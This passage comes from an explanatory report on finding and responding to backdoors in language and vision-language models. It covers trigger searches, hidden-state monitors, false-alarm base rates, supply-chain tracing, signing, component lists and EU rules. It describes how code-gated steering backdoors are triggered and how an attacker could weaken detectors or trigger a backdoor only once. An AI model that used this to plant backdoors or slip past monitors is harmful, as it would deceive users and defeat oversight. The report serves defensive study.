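*M* is lower for tokens that push harder towards the target answer, *C* is the penalty, and the lowest *J* is the most suspicious.

| Token | M | C | J | Rank by M | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports results for this approach on four language models. The search recovered a one-token trigger in 10 out of 10 attempts in every test, and scored between 24 and 30 out of 30 for a three-token trigger. The total of 30 suggests that the three-token score counts individual tokens over ten attempts, so the share of complete triggers recovered may be lower.

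The penalty could make a steering backdoor harder to find. A refusal vector points towards the model's ordinary refusals, so the trigger moves the hidden state in the direction the search penalizes. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar penalty still worked on triggers that resembled the target class, but that work was on image classifiers.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no clean examples and no guess about the backdoor's behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's attention and output. Microsoft tested it on language models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports a low false-positive rate. The scanner works best when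 the trigger always produces the same answer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it recovered a working trigger in most of six models backdoored to write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

Microsoft also found that part of a trigger phrase, sometimes a single token, often activates a backdoor in the model's weights. A single-token search can therefore find some weight backdoors with longer triggers, but it cannot find a gate in the code that requires the whole phrase.

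*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMDET, the best-tested method for vision-language models, which is designed for text encoders like CLIP's. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger attracts so much attention that the representations of all the words in the prompt become similar. AMDET searches for an artificial token representation that has this effect. On 3,600 backdoored and clean models, its F1 score, which combines the share of backdoors found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 89.9 per cent. A scan takes about five minutes on one graphics card. AMDET does not reveal the trigger word, and it needs an extra step to rule out false alarms, because even OpenAI's official CLIP has features that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them.

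A token search never changes the picture, so finding triggers in pictures requires other methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that trigger reconstruction misses the backdoor if it cannot reproduce the trigger's precise form. *EntropyScan* (2026) avoids this problem by assessing the whole model by its attention to the picture, without looking for a trigger.

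Microsoft's scanner and AMDET are unsuitable for finding the trigger when the gate is in the code. Microsoft's scanner relies on the model reproducing poisoned training examples, and the attacker used none. AMDET varies the numbers that represent a token, but the gate reads the token's identifier, so the search would never activate it. Trying every token is slower, but it will activate any gate that responds to a single token.

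## Monitoring hidden states while the model runs

A search before deployment can miss a trigger, such as a phrase of several words. The team can keep looking after deployment by measuring the hidden states on every input and flagging any that change them in an unusual way. Briglia and colleagues built such a detector and tested it on two of their own backdoors. It doesn't need a reference implementation or a guess about the trigger, but it can catch a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger.

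### Comparing each layer with the next

Each layer of a language model calculates an update and adds it to the hidden state it received, so the state usually changes gradually from one layer to the next. A steering vector can cause a sudden change. The detector measures such changes with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths:

*cosine similarity of a and b = a·b / (length of a × length of b)*

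The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists ranges from 1 when they point the same way to −1 when they point in opposite directions.

In the earlier two-number example, an ordinary question had the hidden state (1, 2), and the trigger changed it to (4, 2). Suppose the layer before produced (1, 3). Without the trigger, the dot product of (1, 3) and (1, 2) is 7 and their lengths are about 3.16 and 2.24, so their cosine similarity is about 0.99. With the trigger, the dot product of (1, 3) and (4, 2) is 10 and the length of (4, 2) is about 4.47, so the similarity falls to about 0.71.

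Neighbouring layers are often very similar on clean inputs. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports similarities above 95 per cent between some of the later layers of a language model. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) reports that layers closer together are more alike in an image model. Similarity still varies between pairs of neighbouring layers, so the detector has to learn what is normal for each pair.

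The detector describes each query to BLIP, the image-search model, with 12 numbers. It describes each question to Qwen3-VL with 108 numbers, three similarities for each of 36 steps between layers. One similarity compares the hidden states of all the tokens joined into one long list, another compares their averages, and the third compares only the last token's hidden state.

### How an Isolation Forest finds unusual inputs

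Briglia and colleagues collected these numbers for clean inputs. They used ordinary search queries for BLIP and, for Qwen3-VL, questions from VQAv2, a public collection of questions about images. They then trained an Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding unusual examples. The method builds many trees, as described in scikit-learn's *IsolationForest*, the documentation for a widely used version. For each tree, it picks one of the numbers at random, picks a random cut between that number's lowest and highest values, and splits the examples at that cut. It then splits each group again in the same way. An unusual example tends to end up alone after only a few cuts, so an input with a short average path through the trees is probably unusual.

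Suppose the similarity between two particular layers is between 0.97 and 0.99 for all but one of the clean examples, and 0.93 for that one. A random cut between 0.93 and 0.99 has a two in three chance of separating that example from all the others. If a triggered input later has a similarity of 0.71, it falls on the same side of every such cut as the 0.93 example and gets the same short path.

A tree uses only a few of the similarities for any one input. With scikit-learn's default settings, it learns from at most 256 examples and makes at most eight cuts along any path. If an input were unusual in only one of 108 similarities, most trees would never use that one. The detector's success with Qwen3-VL therefore suggests that the trigger changed many of them, which is plausible because every later layer computes from the altered state.

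Finally, the defender runs the forest on additional clean inputs and chooses a threshold for how unusual an input must be to raise an alert. With a higher threshold, the defender gets fewer false alarms but misses more triggered inputs.

### What the detector caught

Briglia and colleagues tested the detector on the biased search in BLIP and the refusal backdoor in Qwen3-VL. They also identified the word or token that contributed most to each input's score and checked whether removing it cleared the alert.

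| | BLIP, biased search | Qwen3-VL, refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs flagged | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 500 of 500 (100%) |
| Clean inputs wrongly flagged | 9.93% | 2.6% |
| Trigger correctly identified as the main cause | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Alert cleared by removing the trigger | 87.8% | 98.2% |

The detector did best on refusals, where a team needs it least because users would report them anyway. In the biased search, which is harder to notice, it missed about one triggered query in 13 and wrongly flagged one clean query in ten.

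The false-positive rate for Qwen3-VL is fairly reliable, because Briglia and colleagues set the threshold on 500 clean questions and measured the rate on another 500. The rate corresponds to 13 false alarms, so the true rate is probably between 1.5 and 4.4 per cent. For BLIP, they chose a threshold meant to flag 10 per cent of clean queries and do not describe testing it on a separate set. The measured rate of 9.93 per cent may therefore mostly reflect that target, and the rate on new queries could be higher.

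Neither test shows whether the detector reacted only to the steering vector or partly to the trigger word, because the clean inputs did not contain the trigger. BLIP's trigger was a Cyrillic letter inside an English word, which could produce unusual hidden states even in a model without a backdoor. Running the detector on the original model, with the trigger in the text, would separate the two explanations. If it raised nearly as many alerts there, it would be detecting the odd spelling.

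Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) had already faced the same problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob, so a detector could do well just by recognising the names. When they used 16 names for each role and tested on names the detectors had not seen, one of their standard detectors did no better on all but one dataset, and often did much worse.

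### Tracing an alert to a word

The trigger was the top-ranked cause for 499 of the 500 Qwen3-VL questions and 1,410 of the 1,500 BLIP queries, even though the detector receives only the similarities between layers and not the words themselves. A team that didn't know the trigger could therefore learn it from the alerts.

Removing the trigger cleared the alert for 491 of the Qwen3-VL questions. For BLIP, 1,386 of the 1,500 queries raised an alert, and removing the altered word or restoring its normal spelling cleared 1,318 of those alerts, or about 95 per cent.

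An alert that clears when a word is removed is, on its own, weak evidence of a backdoor, because removing a harmless but unusual word that caused a false alarm would probably clear the alert too. Briglia and colleagues warn that an alert shows only that an input produced hidden states unlike those of the clean examples, not that the model has an architectural backdoor.

### Why most alerts are false when the trigger is rare

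Suppose one query in 10,000 contains the trigger. Out of a million queries to Qwen3-VL, the detector flags all 100 that contain it, but also 2.6 per cent of the other 999,900, or about 26,000, so only about 0.4 per cent of the alerts are real. Out of a million queries to BLIP, it flags about 92 triggered queries and 99,300 clean ones, so only about 0.1 per cent of the alerts are real.

The general formula is:

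*share of alerts that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)*

Here *p* is the share of inputs that contain the trigger, *d* is the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags, and *f* is the false-positive rate. The result depends heavily on *p*.

| Inputs that contain the trigger | Real alerts, Qwen3-VL | Real alerts, BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 0.9% |
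| 1 in 100 | 28% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 51% |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems. The same is true of monitoring hidden states, where even a perfect detection rate would barely improve the figures for BLIP. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01 per cent for half of the alerts to be real, 260 times lower than the rate for Qwen3-VL.

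For a service that answers 10,000 questions a day, the Qwen3-VL detector would raise about 260 false alarms and one real alert daily. Reviewing each for five minutes would take almost 22 hours. Blocking every flagged question would avoid this work, but it would reject about 260 legitimate questions a day. It would also be useless against a backdoor meant to make the model refuse, because the user would get no answer either way.

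### When many alerts point to the same word

The team can count the alerts for each word instead of investigating every alert. This works because false alarms should be spread over many words, while nearly all the real ones point to the trigger.

The count has to allow for how often people use the word, because a word as common as "what" will be linked to many false alarms by chance. A better measure is how often an input containing the word raises an alert mainly because of it. In the Qwen3-VL test, this rate was close to 100 per cent for the trigger. For an ordinary word, it should average no more than the false-positive rate of 2.6 per cent.

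Suppose a rare word appears in three questions, and all three raise an alert that points to it. If each question had an independent 2.6 per cent chance of a false alarm, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 57,000 times. With BLIP's higher false-positive rate, they would occur about once in 1,000 times, and the team would need five alerts out of five for comparable evidence. A service whose users type many thousands of rare words should expect a few coincidences and wait for more alerts before drawing a conclusion.

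However, false alarms aren't fully independent. A medical term or a foreign word might produce unusual hidden states every time, for harmless reasons. The team should therefore treat a word with many alerts as a candidate and test it the same way as in a search before deployment. If the word has the same effect in a reference implementation, the supplied code is not the cause.

This method works only if several people use the trigger, or one person uses it repeatedly. An attacker who needs to activate the backdoor only once would leave a single alert among thousands.

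### Limits of the test

Briglia and colleagues tested the detector on two tasks. They did not test it on the image generators, on the backdoor that makes a model call harmful pictures harmless, or on the one that promotes BMWs. They also set it up for their own steering backdoors, so its success rate could be lower on unfamiliar ones. They expect an attacker who knew about the detector could weaken the signal it relies on.

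The detector needs clean examples from the task the model will perform. A detector trained on questions about holiday photographs could raise many false alarms when the model reads invoices. *TMT* (2026) raises the same concern about models that control robots, where an unfamiliar task can look abnormal even without an attack.

Collecting clean examples is also harder for a real team than it was in the experiment, where the clean Qwen3-VL questions used to set the threshold did not contain the trigger. A team that does not know the trigger cannot remove it from its examples, and a word as common as "image" will probably be in some of them. Suppose 5 per cent of the examples contain the trigger, and the team sets the threshold to flag the most unusual 2.6 per cent. Even if every flagged example contained the trigger, almost half of the triggered examples would pass as normal. The team should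 therefore check the model's answers to the examples for unexplained refusals or errors before training the detector.

The team must also be able to measure hidden states, which it can do if it runs the model itself. A customer who queries someone else's service receives only the answers. A team that runs the model should take the measurements with its own code, because the supplied package is what it is checking.

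### How other detectors compare

*DUP* (2025) looked for backdoors in the changes between layers before Briglia and colleagues did. It combines two signs in language models, unusual hidden states at selected layers and unusual changes from one layer to the next. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) is the closest comparison and the broader test, covering 56 combinations of model, backdoor and hidden behaviour. All its models are text-only, and all the backdoors are in the weights.

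Their detector subtracts each layer's hidden state from the next and keeps every number in the result. Like CleanSight, it measures how many standard deviations each number is from its clean average, so a small shift counts heavily in a number that normally varies little. In the two-number example, the ordinary difference is (1, 2) − (1, 3) = (0, −1) and the triggered one is (3, −1). If the first number has a standard deviation of 0.1, the trigger moves it by 30 standard deviations. Cosine similarity loses this detail because it reduces the whole change to one number.

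When Min and colleagues compared 16 signals on Llama 3, including cosine similarity, these differences best separated triggered from clean inputs. A team building a new monitor should probably start with them, although nobody has compared them with cosine similarity on a steering backdoor in a vision-language model. The layer with the strongest signal varied with the model and the backdoor, so a monitor should cover all layers.

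| Model | Triggered inputs missed | Clean inputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 12.5% |

One failed case in each model accounts for most of the misses in Qwen2.5-14B and about half of those in Llama 3. In both cases, the model also showed the backdoor's behaviour on clean inputs, and the detector missed about 77 per cent of the triggered inputs because they looked almost the same as the clean ones. Min and colleagues exclude these cases from their headline averages of 1.3 and 4.2 per cent, but a team that has downloaded an unknown model cannot do so. The cases also support the worry about common triggers, because a detector that learns what is normal from a misbehaving model will treat the misbehaviour as normal.

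The false-positive rates are higher than in either test by Briglia and colleagues. Min and colleagues aimed for 10 per cent and attribute the excess to having only 200 clean examples. They also found that general instructions did not work as clean examples for a model that handles email or questions about code. But their detector slows the model by less than 0.1 per cent and classifies each input before the model writes anything. When they tested backdoors trained to avoid the detector, it still caught most triggered inputs in nearly every case, but it missed 76.5 per cent in the worst case.

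Johnston and colleagues tested many kinds of detector on two language models, and none worked for every model and task. On tasks other than arithmetic, the detectors' average results for Llama 3.1 were all mediocre, and many were close to guessing. Good results on image search and refusal are therefore limited evidence that a detector will work on another task.

A monitor that looks for one concept can miss a backdoor even when the hidden states carry a signal of it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with a harmless backdoor that switches its answers from English to French. Tools that identify the language of a hidden state labelled the triggered text as English until late in the model. Detectors that look for any unusual change avoid this weakness but raise more false alarms. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tunes a model to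 report when someone has added a steering vector to its hidden states. This would be awkward for a downloaded model, because the team would have to retrain the model it suspects and then rely on its answers.

Other methods use evidence besides hidden states. *Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tracks attention and output probabilities over a model's first few tokens, but to remove poisoned examples from training data rather than to monitor a model in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) makes many small random changes to the model's weights and compares how the error changes on an input and on a set of trusted examples. The errors should rise and fall together if the input relies on the same parts of the model as the trusted examples, so the method flags inputs for which they don't. This could complement a hidden-state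 monitor because it uses different evidence, but it requires running the model many times, and the published tests cover backdoors in the weights, not in the code.

Keenan and colleagues report an AUROC of at least 0.98 for backdoors in language models. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen triggered input a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is a poor guide to a monitor's performance in use because it averages over all thresholds, including those that would raise far too many false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64 per cent of cases at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 per cent. Before choosing a monitor, a team should decide how many false alarms it can handle in a day and compare detection rates at that level.

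## Tracing a model's origin and responding to a compromise

A team that finds a backdoor in one service has to assume that other services use the same code. To find those services, the team needs to know where each file came from and which models people have built with it. Many public models come without these records, so a team should keep its own from the day it downloads a model.

### How one altered file reaches several services

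According to Briglia and colleagues, all the CLIP encoders in their image generators share one code file in the Transformers library, `modeling_clip.py`. Different CLIP models run this code with different weights.

Suppose an attacker publishes a package advertised as a faster way to run CLIP. Its copy of this file contains a gate and a steering vector for violence. A company uses the package in two products, then fine-tunes its search model and gives a copy to a partner.

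| Service | How it gets the altered file | What the trigger does |
|---|---|---|
| A drawing program that customers download | The company includes the package in the program | Adds violence to the picture |
| The company's photo-search website | The company installs the package on its server | Moves violent photographs up the results |
| The partner's product search | The company supplies the file with the fine-tuned model | Probably the same, unless fine-tuning has weakened the effect |

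The partner never installed the attacker's package, so the package would not appear in the partner's list of installed software. Users of the first two services might also report problems that seem unrelated, one with drawings and one with search results.

A question-answering service built on LLaVA would load the altered file too, because the file also defines CLIP's image encoder. The trigger would do nothing there, since LLaVA does not use CLIP's text encoder. The trigger might also have little effect in a service that uses a different CLIP model, because the attacker measured the vector on one set of weights. A service can therefore behave normally and still contain the altered file.

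Briglia and colleagues did not test the same altered encoder in both image generation and search, so the example is something the shared code makes possible, not a result they measured.

A fine-tuned model on Hugging Face may include its own copy of the original Python files, or its `auto_map` entry may point to the repository they came from. If the original publisher fixes the code, a model that points to the latest version will receive the fix, but a copied file will stay unchanged.

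### How far flagged models spread

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. They searched public code and hosted apps for the models' names, and looked for fine-tuned models that named one of them as their base. The last column covers one of these models, a sentiment classifier with about 655,000 downloads.

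| Where the models turned up | Flagged models found there | Places that use them | Places that use the sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories | 449 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages | Container images from five repositories |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 | 419 models | 24 models |
| Apps on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 apps | 82 apps |

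These numbers measure the spread of flagged models, not of working attacks. The flagged model referenced most often in code is a tiny one from Hugging Face itself, which developers use mainly in automated tests.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some fine-tuned versions of the classifier may have inherited its unsafe pickle file. Only four of the 24 versions have moved to safetensors. Most had not been scanned, but several triggered warnings about the code their pickle files import. Those files need checking, but a warning does not prove that they contain the original's harmful commands, because saving a fine-tuned model normally writes a new pickle file. An architectural backdoor spreads more easily in this respect because people copy Python files unchanged.

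The researchers also looked for recurring patterns in how 817 repositories load flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of the model's origin. Their method could have missed unusual checks, or checks in a different part of a project, but the finding suggests that most developers rely on the loading library's defaults.

### What hashes, signatures and build records prove

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
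|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file is identical to the one with the published hash | Who made the file, or whether it is safe |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key or account signed these files, and nobody has changed them since | That the signer is honest or still controls the key |
| Signed build record | The signer states that a certain process made the file from certain inputs | That the inputs were safe or the statement is true |
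| Component list | The list's author names these parts | That the list is complete or the parts are safe |

To sign a model, the publisher's software computes a hash of every file and lists the hashes in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The publisher then signs the manifest. The user's software computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. If an attacker changes one character of `modeling_clip.py`, the file's hash will no longer match the one in the manifest.

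The user also has to know whose signature to expect. An impostor can put a valid signature on a copied model, and a user who checks only that a signature exists would accept it. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes the signer's identity as an input.

A dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored model the same way it signs any other model. An attacker who gains control of a publisher's release process, as the LiteLLM attackers did, can also sign one.

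*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes how publishers commonly sign a model's weights but not its templates and other files that people often edit. An attacker can change those unsigned files without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole package and checking the signature whenever the model runs would prevent this, but the paper reports that open model hubs rarely do so.

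Even a signature on the whole model package does not cover code that the user installed separately, such as the Python package that contained the altered file in the example. A lock file would record that package's hash, but the first version the company installed already contained the backdoor, so the recorded hash would be that of the backdoored version.

A build record can help detect when an attacker has bypassed the normal release process. If a publisher's genuine releases always come with a record that links them to public source code, a release without one is suspicious. But if the attacker has changed the source code, the publisher's model will have a backdoor even though its build record is accurate.

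### The state of model signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which maintains a common format for signing models, released version 1.0 of its software in April 2025. Version 1.1 followed around October 2025, with support for hardware security keys. In July 2026, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, said on OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS* (2026) that version 1.2 would follow soon.

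Version 2 is meant to combine signatures, build records and test results in one file. The group has not settled on the file's format. One proposal puts each statement on its own line, but Maruseac pointed out that somebody could delete a line. A user might then see a valid signature and not know that a statement was missing.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets and models, so that Kaggle's upload software signs each model and its servers check the signature. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and similar libraries will one day refuse to load a model whose signature fails the check. For now, users generally have to check signatures themselves, and he acknowledges that hubs and software libraries still need to adopt the format.

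### What a component list should contain

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the parts in a piece of software. With good SBOMs, the company in the example could search for the attacker's package and find both of its products within seconds. The partner could do the same only if the company had listed the package as part of the fine-tuned model.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in other countries updated their advice on these lists in July 2026. According to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a list should include a hash of each component and the list author's signature. It should cover every component, including dependencies of dependencies, and state what its author does not know. CISA also advises authors to record copied code as a separate version of the original project. This would help with a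 file such as `modeling_clip.py`, which a developer can copy without installing the package it came from. However, authors may leave out files that are not code, so the weights could be missing.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a companion list for AI systems in May. The group asks for a hash of each model, the earlier model it came from and the packages it depends on. One of its examples of a model hash is a hash of the weights, so a publisher could follow the guidance without giving a hash of the model definition. Buyers should ask for both hashes. The group also warns that a list is not enough by itself and has to be linked to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Those tools will find a backdoor only after somebody has discovered and reported it.

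An automatically generated component list may add little evidence. The generator used in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) collects information already published in a model's Hugging Face repository, so it may be unable to identify a base model that the publisher left out.

Such omissions appear to be common. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. Their publishers name a base model for 29.6 per cent of them and training data for 7.1 per cent. Some of the others were trained from scratch and have no base model, so the share of fine-tuned models with a named base must be higher than 29.6 per cent.

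OpenSSF's GUAC tool can combine component lists and build records from many projects. In Maruseac's example, a team marks a dataset as withdrawn because it is too old to use, and GUAC lists every model that depends on it. The same search would work for an altered code file if each model's records list the file.

### Responding to a suspected backdoor

The team should preserve the files as soon as it suspects a backdoor, because doing so takes little effort and the evidence may soon disappear. If the team confirms the backdoor, it should work through all six steps.

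1. Preserve the files. Copy the model package, the installed Python packages, the lock file and any container image, and record their hashes. Keep the logs as well, because they can show which requests contained the trigger. If the publisher's repository is still online, save the exact version that the service used.
2. Stop the affected service. Disconnect it from its users, but do not delete the machine. Code that added a backdoor could also have stolen passwords, so replace any passwords and keys stored on that machine, using a different computer. Return to an older version only if it predates the altered file.
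3. Replace the model definition in every service that loads the altered file, using trusted code in a fresh software environment, as described earlier.
4. Find derived models and copies of the file. Search storage and container images for the file's hash, then for the added lines, because changing a single space gives the file a new hash. Search public sites for models that name the suspect model as their base. Such searches miss private and renamed copies, so also ask everyone who received the model.
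5. Test again. Run the same inputs, with and without the trigger, through the preserved model and its replacement. Test each service separately, because the backdoor may affect them differently.
6. Notify the publisher, the hub and other users. Give them the exact version, the file's hash and the added lines.

Replacing the code may not repair data that the backdoored model has already produced. Suppose the photo-search website also stores encodings of written captions. If a caption contained the trigger, its stored encoding still includes the steering vector, so the company has to encode those captions again. Likewise, a service that used a backdoored model to screen uploads should recheck the pictures it approved.

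Removing the steering vector could cause new errors in a fine-tuned model that has learned to compensate for it. In that case, repeating the fine-tuning from clean weights with clean code would be safer.

The team should share the trigger privately at first, because publishing it would let anyone activate the backdoor in services that still have the altered file. If the publisher may be responsible, the team should contact the hub first, since a warning could lead the publisher to delete the repository or replace the files.

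### When the Cyber Resilience Act requires a report

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software on the EU market. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most of the Act's other rules apply from 11 December 2027.

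The company that sells the drawing program is a manufacturer under the Act. If it learned that somebody had used the backdoor, the company would probably have to report this, even though another party supplied the altered file. Open Source Solutions, a consultancy, notes that a business distributing a container image under its own brand is responsible even for flaws in parts it did not write.

The photo-search website would probably fall outside the Act, although it contains the same file. The European Commission's guidance of July 2026 excludes software that runs remotely and that users only access, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The Act might apply if the company also sold an app that needed the search server to work, because such a server can count as part of the product. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to rely on it (*EU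 Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

From December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. They need only list top-level dependencies and do not have to publish the SBOM, so a customer may be unable to use it to find a copied model definition.

### Where open-source exemptions leave gaps

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a volunteer who releases a free text encoder and earns no money from it generally has no duties, even if many commercial products use it. Organisations that give lasting support to open-source projects for commercial use are "stewards", with lighter duties than commercial manufacturers. A company that puts the encoder in a product is responsible for it, but may know little about how the volunteer made it.

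Many downloadable models may not qualify for this treatment. BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of open-source software, which requires a licence that lets people freely use, change and redistribute the software. A model whose licence forbids certain uses may not meet that definition.

The EU's AI Act has separate cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attacks, including tampering with the pre-trained components used in training. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. An ordinary photo search or drawing program would not normally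 count as high-risk.

The AI Act also has an open-source gap. Suppliers normally have to agree in writing to give the provider of a high-risk system the information and help it needs. The Act exempts suppliers who publish components under an open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The provider could therefore be responsible for a backdoor in an open-source text encoder but have no right to information from the encoder's publisher.

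The table compares these duties as of December 2026.

| Who | Cyber Resilience Act | Cybersecurity under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A company that sells software containing a model | Reporting now, full rules from December 2027 | Applies if the system is high-risk, from 2027 or 2028 |
| A company that offers a model only through a website | Usually none | The same |
| A volunteer who publishes a free model | Usually none | Usually none |
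| An open-source steward | A security policy, cooperation with authorities and some reporting | Usually none |
| A model hub | Usually none for hosting alone | Usually none for hosting alone |
| An organisation that only uses the system | None | For high-risk systems, a duty to monitor use, and to suspend it and tell the provider if a risk appears |

The US guidance on component lists is voluntary. CISA states that its minimum elements create no new requirements, and Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes the G7 list for AI the same way. However, CISA advises buyers to ask for component lists and cover them in contracts. A buyer can use the contract to require what the guidance leaves optional, such as a hash of the model definition and prompt notice of any compromise. Someone who downloads a free model usually has no contract to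 negotiate.
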